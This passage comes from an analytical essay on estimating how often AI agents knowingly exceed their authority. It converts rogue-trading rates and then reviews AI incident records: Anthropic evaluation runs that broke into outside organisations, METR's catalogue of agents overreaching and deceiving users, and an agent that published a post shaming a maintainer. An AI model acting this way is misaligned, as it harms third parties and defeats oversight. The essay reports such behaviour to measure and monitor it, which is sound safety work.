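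Refusing to assign a value to p, the agent's propensity relative to a human trader's, seems right for the central estimate. But a company that publishes "0.01 events a year" without mentioning propensity has in effect set p to 1, and readers will use the figure that way. Publishing 0.01 × p is better, because the company can then ask what value of p would change its decision. If it can tolerate 0.1 events a year, p must be no higher than 10, and the evidence doesn't rule out a higher value. A hard cap on each loss is valuable partly because it works whatever the agent's motives are. With a cap of $1 million, the expected loss is at most $10,000 × p a year, which is $1 million even if p is 100.

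The factor p applies only to human rates. If the chance of misconduct per opportunity comes from tests of the AI agents themselves, it already reflects their willingness to misbehave, so applying p would count that willingness twice.

### Four conditions for an adjustment

An adjustment for speed or capability seems defensible if it meets four conditions. It should have a stated mechanism by which the difference changes the number or size of events. Someone should have measured that effect on AI systems. The adjustment should not overlap with the denominator or with another adjustment. And it should give roughly the right answer when applied to past cases, human or automated.

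| Adjustment | Mechanism | Measured on AI systems | Overlap | Past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate × 100 for pace | More occasions to misbehave | The pace, but not its effect | With any count of decisions | Untested |
| Loss per hour × hours to detection | A loss grows until someone stops it | A company can run a drill | With loss rates from human cases | Fits, if the inputs are right |
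| Hard cap on severity | The system rejects the action | A company can try to break it | With reachable capital as a denominator | Unenforced limits failed |
| Share of bad actions that review catches | Review stops the act | Yes, with planted errors | With approval rules already in the cap | Mixed |
| Event rate × time horizon | None | The horizon, but not its effect | With pace, if used as working time | Untested |
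| Propensity factor | Different motives | Disputed | With failure rates from AI tests | Untested |

Knight and Leeson can be used to test the fourth condition. Multiplying Leeson's total loss by Knight's speed advantage of 2,300 gives a predicted loss of about $3 trillion, more than 6,000 times too high. Including the 45-minute duration removes the error, but only because the loss per hour was calculated from the loss itself. A fairer test uses what Knight knew the day before. Its managers would probably have entered the $2 million limit as the most the account could lose, and the estimate would have been too low by a factor of 230. Société Générale would have made the same mistake with Kerviel's limit. The form of the calculation holds up in both cases, but it should not include a limit that nobody has tried to break.

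The adjustment for pace fails for lack of a measurement that a company could make. It could give identical agents the same kind of work in a sandbox at two workloads, one ten times the other, and count how many agents in each group exceed their authority for the first time. The busier group should have ten times as many onsets if they rise in proportion to workload, but only about three times as many if they rise with its square root (an exponent of one half). Ten onsets in the slower group would be just about enough to distinguish the two cases if the onsets were independent. Onsets among copies of one model probably would not be, so the company would need varied tasks and more runs.

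The four conditions work better as a rule for what goes into the central estimate than as a guide to what a company should worry about, because the fourth excludes whatever is new. No past trader could copy himself or work at a thousand desks, so no record can show that an adjustment for such abilities works, yet leaving it out assumes that they make no difference. An adjustment that fails the conditions can still appear beside the central estimate as a scenario, with its assumed value stated: "0.01 events a year, or 0.1 if these agents are ten times as willing as traders to break the rules."

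## Checking the converted rate against AI incident records

Analysts use scenarios for how willing AI agents are to break rules because they lack data, which should improve as companies run more agents. An analyst therefore needs to decide in advance how quickly AI incident records will replace the human rate as the basis for the estimate. Otherwise, the analyst may be tempted to dismiss a year without incidents as too short to count, and the first incident as bad luck.

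### Adding AI experience to the human record

A standard rule for counts of rare events is the gamma-Poisson update. It treats the human record as a small amount of earlier experience with AI agents, then adds the real experience to it:

updated rate = (w × human events + AI events) ÷ (w × human exposure + AI exposure)

The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much each trader-year counts as evidence about an agent-year. In the shared example, traders had 10 events in 1,000,000 trader-years. At a weight of 1%, that record counts as 0.1 events in 10,000 agent-years. The starting rate is still 1 event per 100,000 agent-years, but new evidence can now change it.

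Suppose the company runs its 1,000 agents for a year. If there are no events, the updated rate is 0.1 ÷ 11,000, or about 9 in a million. If there is one event, it is 1.1 ÷ 11,000, or 100 in a million, which is ten times the earlier estimate. A year without events changes the estimate little because such a year was already about 99% likely.

The Poisson distribution describes how the count varies around a given rate, and the gamma distribution describes the analyst's uncertainty about that rate. The formula gives only the mean of the gamma distribution. After one event, the 95% range runs from about 3 to 350 in a million, so the figure of 100 in a million should always appear with this range.

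### Choosing the weight

The weight matters much more after an event than before one. This table shows the updated rate per million agent-years after the company's first 1,000:

| Weight | Human record counts as | Rate after no event | Rate after one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 events in 1,000,000 agent-years | 10 | 11 |
| 10% | 1 event in 100,000 | 9.9 | 20 |
| 1% | 0.1 events in 10,000 | 9.1 | 100 |
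| 0.1% | 0.01 events in 1,000 | 5 | 505 |

Giving the rogue trading data full weight seems to make the estimate too slow to change. A company that has just caught one of its agents hiding a loss would raise its estimate by only a tenth. But at a weight of 0.1%, a single year without incidents halves the estimated rate, even though everyone expected no incidents that year.

One way to choose the weight is to decide how many agent-years should count as much as the whole human record. Choosing 10,000 gives a weight of 1%. The number of agent-years should be higher if the agents do a trader's job under a trader's limits, and lower if they work in a field with different temptations and supervision. This choice is a judgement, but once several groups of agents have measured rates, analysts could base the weight on how far the converted rates were from the measured ones.

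A low weight doesn't account for the possibility that the denominator is wrong. Measuring exposure by decisions gave an estimate of one event per 1,000 agent-years, a hundred times the starting rate. If an uncertain rate averages one event per 100,000 agent-years, the chance that the true rate is at least a hundred times higher cannot exceed 1%, whatever the weight. At a weight of 1%, that chance is below one in a million under the gamma distribution.

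An analyst who takes the per-decision estimate seriously should therefore give it its own probability. Suppose that probability is 10%, with the other 90% on the trader-year estimate. A year with no events among the 1,000 agents lowers the per-decision estimate's probability to about 4%, and one event raises it to about 80%. The updated rate after that event is roughly 800 in a million, eight times the figure from the simple update. This method seems better than the simple update while the choice of denominator is still in dispute.

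The AI exposure may also need a discount, because correlated copies provide less evidence than the same number of independent agents, and monitoring misses some events. If a company would detect only half of these events, its 1,000 agent-years should count as 500.

### How long a clean record has to be

Some analysts may distrust the human record so much that they set w to 0. After a year without events, the formula then gives a rate of zero, which is hard to believe. The rule of three gives an upper limit instead. If n agent-years pass without an event, and events are independent, the rate is below 3 ÷ n at 95% confidence. It works because a rate of 3 ÷ n would produce an empty record only about 5% of the time:

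e^−3 ≈ 0.05

For the company's first 1,000 agent-years, the limit is 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the traders' rate. Ruling out the traders' rate of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 agent-years without an event. If one event occurs, the requirement rises to about 474,000. If monitoring catches only half of all events, it takes 600,000 agent-years with no detected events.

Companies could pool their records to collect enough data for this check sooner. They would all have to count the same kind of event, and because many of them would be running the same few models, their records would not be fully independent.

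### Counts that come with an exposure

Anthropic has published several counts together with the number of transcripts or runs behind them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six runs broke into outside organisations' systems, out of 141,006 in which Claude could have reached the internet. In August, Anthropic found a seventh run, and its later search of 481 million transcripts added no others as serious. Four of the seven attacked the same company in repeats of one exercise, so Anthropic counts seven runs as four incidents. With runs or transcripts as the exposure, the events should be runs too:

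| Runs with harmful actions | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |
| 7 | 9.2 million transcripts that the first screen flagged | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 6 | 141,006 runs with possible internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
| 9 | 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's exercise | 1 in 4.8 |

The rates in the first and third rows differ by a factor of about 2,900, even though they count nearly the same break-ins, because the exposure measure in the first row includes so much unrelated material. The third row is closer to a rate per opportunity. The UK exercise involved different events, and Anthropic notes that the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, so every run offered the opportunity.

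None of these rows is a rate of rogue trading. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing they were in a simulation, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. An analyst counting only knowing overreach would then have had to reconsider the first three incidents, even though the events had not changed.

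Anthropic also found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. The count is therefore zero under the strictest definition, which covers only overreach that the agent knows about and hides. Applying the rule of three to that zero and 481 million transcripts would be wrong, because the first screen selected for signs of internet access and could have missed an agent that lied about an offline task.

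The check would also require converting the transcripts into agent-years. If they averaged 15 minutes, the 481 million transcripts would equal about 14,000 years of continuous running. The seven break-in runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, so an average could obscure large differences in run length.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives only an upper limit on how often monitoring caught the model exceeding its permissions during internal use. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of completions, where a completion is one response from the model. If each of the company's 500 million decisions took one completion, that limit would allow up to 50,000 events a year. It is compatible with the per-decision estimate of one event, but also with an estimate thousands of times higher. Anthropic gives the same limit for Claude Opus 5, so readers cannot tell from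 the published figures which model exceeds its permissions more often.

### How the detector changes the count

Even with a known total, the incident count depends on who or what is checking. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) applied several kinds of check to 107 sessions. Of these, 55 (51%) were flagged by at least one check, but only six (6%) were flagged by the check on whether the agent's actions had executed properly. Most such problems are probably not deliberate overreach, but a company that changed its monitoring software could see a jump of this size without any change in its agents.

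*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents for misalignment between the agent and the developer. If one session in a code repository contained misalignment, the next did too in 51.9% of cases, compared with 33.6% if the first session contained none. If those probabilities stayed constant, about 41% of sessions would contain misalignment.

That category is far too broad to compare with rogue trading, but the clustering matters because a Poisson interval assumes that sessions fail independently, and these don't. Some of the clustering may come from differences between repositories, since a confusing codebase will cause trouble in many sessions. An analyst can reduce the problem by counting repositories or deployments as the independent units.

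The study also found that misalignment per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. If deliberate overreach fell too, which nobody has shown, data from older agent-years would overstate the current rate, so the estimate should give agent-years less weight the older they are.

### METR's collection of incidents

METR's catalogue is closer to rogue trading in what it counts. It contains 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention:

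| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR's scores for overreach and deception each have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, from routine checks to an active human investigation. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

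The 25 incidents are the closest AI equivalent to a list of rogue traders. But METR doesn't give the total agent activity that produced them, so a rate can't be calculated. The agents' rate would match the traders' 1 in 100,000 if the incidents came from 2.5 million agent-years, and would be a hundred times higher if they came from 25,000.

Finding that total afterwards would not be enough, because METR did not select the incidents to measure how often they occur. It found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations and included the 18 that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It included public cases that had enough detail to grade. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 24, which probably reflects what Anthropic publishes as much as how its models behave. A developer that disclosed nothing would have no incidents in the public cases, however its models behaved.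 METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

The catalogue is still useful for studying severity and testing monitors. It also shows that hidden overreach happens, so the true rate is not zero.

### Transcripts that users share

Another way to find incidents is to look for users' complaints. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected posts on the social network X that mentioned AI and some kind of trouble, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search ran from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026:

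| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first screen by a language model | 183,420 |
| Reports scored as credible | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

The 183,420 transcripts are posts that a model had already flagged as possible evidence of misbehaviour. They yielded 698 cases, or 0.4%. This figure is the yield of a search, like the share of tips to a fraud hotline that lead to a case. It is not the rate at which agents misbehave, because the sample leaves out uneventful conversations, which people rarely post.

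The count of 698 incidents also depends heavily on the scoring threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each post out of 9, and incidents with a score of at least 5 counted. Of the 698, 516 scored exactly 5. Raising the threshold to 6 would leave 182 incidents, and raising it to 7 would leave 30. On 52 test posts, the model agreed with the human consensus about as well as the two human reviewers agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but small disagreements around a score of 5 could still change the total a lot.

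The category is also wider than rogue trading. Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they also count behaviour that is only misaligned or only covert. The highest-scoring incident was serious but not hidden: an agent published a blog post shaming a maintainer of a widely used software project who had rejected its code. The harms they describe include a coding agent that misunderstood an instruction to clear a cache and wiped a user's whole drive, which in a bank would be a fat-finger error.

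The trend may be more informative than the total. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold. Public annoyance with AI therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that models may have become more prone to such behaviour or that people were using more agents, though users may also have become better at documenting what went wrong. We cannot separate these explanations without a measure of agent use over the same months.

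### The incident-to-usage index

Trout and colleagues tried to supply the missing denominator for AI as a whole. They wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile, and settled for asking whether incidents or usage had grown faster between 2023 and 2025. Their incident index averages four series:

- incidents involving generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports
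- OpenAI's content moderation actions, the notices it received under EU law and its reports to a US child protection centre
- Anthropic's account bans and its reports to the same centre
- lawsuits involving generative or frontier AI

The usage index averages Google Gemini users, ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed across the industry, and companies' spending on API access to models. API spending is counted twice to offset the consumer measures. Each series starts at 1 in 2023 where data exist. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level.

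Leaving out any one series moves that figure to between 11.2% and 30.9%. When Trout and colleagues left out two at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of the 36 combinations. In the remaining combination, the incident index contained only the companies' own disclosures, which lacked most of their 2023 data.

The size of the fall depends far more on which incidents are divided by which usage. The comparison for OpenAI starts in 2024 because no earlier message counts exist, so the last column converts every ratio to an average yearly figure:

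| Incidents | Usage | Growth in incidents | Growth in usage | Ratio in 2025 | Ratio after an average year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole index | Whole index | 3.8-fold | 19-fold | 19.6% | 44% |
| Public incidents | API spending | about 2-fold | 25-fold | 8.7% | 29% |
| Lawsuits | API spending | about 3-fold | 25-fold | 12.1% | 35% |
| OpenAI's moderation actions and reports | ChatGPT messages, from 2024 | 5.1-fold | 5.8-fold | 87.5% | 87.5% |

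The difference in length explains only part of the gap between 8.7% and 87.5%. Over an average year, public incidents per dollar of API spending fell by 71%, while OpenAI's actions per message fell by 12.5%.

The 8.7% figure has a mismatched denominator. Most incidents in the index happened to consumers, but API spending measures use by companies, so a boom in corporate spending lowers the ratio even if consumer products are no safer. The OpenAI pairing at least takes both figures from one provider, but a company that invests in detection will find more violations, so its ratio can stay high while the true rate of harm falls. The pairing also covers only one year.

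Trout and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Three yearly figures cannot establish a statistical trend, and the incident index mixes actual harm with prevented misuse and unproven legal claims. They suspect that news coverage misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would exaggerate the fall. Token use has multiplied partly because newer models reason at greater length. Companies have reputational reasons not to disclose failures, so the number inside businesses is unknown. The ratio also doesn't measure the absolute level of risk or the size of losses.

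The index's most serious limit for comparison with rogue trading is that it doesn't separate cases of agents knowingly exceeding their authority from other events. Such cases could appear in some of the series, but account bans and moderation actions mostly concern people who misuse AI, and a lawsuit may be about copyright. The index can't be used in the gamma-Poisson update because it provides neither a count of the relevant cases nor an exposure in agent-years.

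Incidents can also rise while the ratio falls. They nearly quadrupled in two years, according to the index's figures. A company whose use of agents grew as fast as the usage index would have almost four times as many incidents, even though each unit of use had become safer.

### What an incident report has to contain

Better records would make most of these repairs unnecessary. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide the causes of incidents into faults in how developers built the system, conditions in which the agent was working, and errors in how it observed, understood, decided or acted. They say investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system, access to it, and information about the agent's tools to tell these causes apart. Public incident databases usually lack the sensitive parts of this information, such as the agent's written reasoning.

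That information also covers much of the numerator of a rate. The last three rows of this table add what a rate needs beyond the cause:

| Information | Use in calculating a rate |
|---|---|
| Activity log with times and the agent's reasoning | Dates the onset, groups connected actions into one event, and helps to judge whether the agent knew it was exceeding its authority |
| Model version, instructions and surrounding software | Identifies which other agents belong in the exposure |
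| Tools and permissions | Shows the reachable capital and the opportunities |
| Date and method of discovery, and share of logs searched | Allows for events that nobody found |
| Loss, including anything recovered | Gives the severity |
| Agent-years, actions with side effects and opportunities, for all similar agents over the same period | Gives the denominator |

Companies without incidents have to report their exposure too. Suppose 100 companies each run 1,000 agents for a year, and one company has a single incident. The rate is 1 in 100,000 agent-years, but it would appear to be 1 in 1,000 if only that company filed a report. The other 99 would need to file only a short annual return, since they have no incident to describe.

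Laws that require incident reports do not by themselves solve this. The EU's AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents, but The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that such duties begin only when a company knows what happened. Regulators also cannot rely on victims to notice incidents. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations its models had broken into, and neither had detected the activity.

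A regulator could therefore ask each company how much it searched as well as what it found. If the company in the shared example checks the logs of ten agents chosen at random and finds nothing, it has ten agent-years of clean record instead of 1,000. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 events per agent-year, or 300 a year across all its agents.
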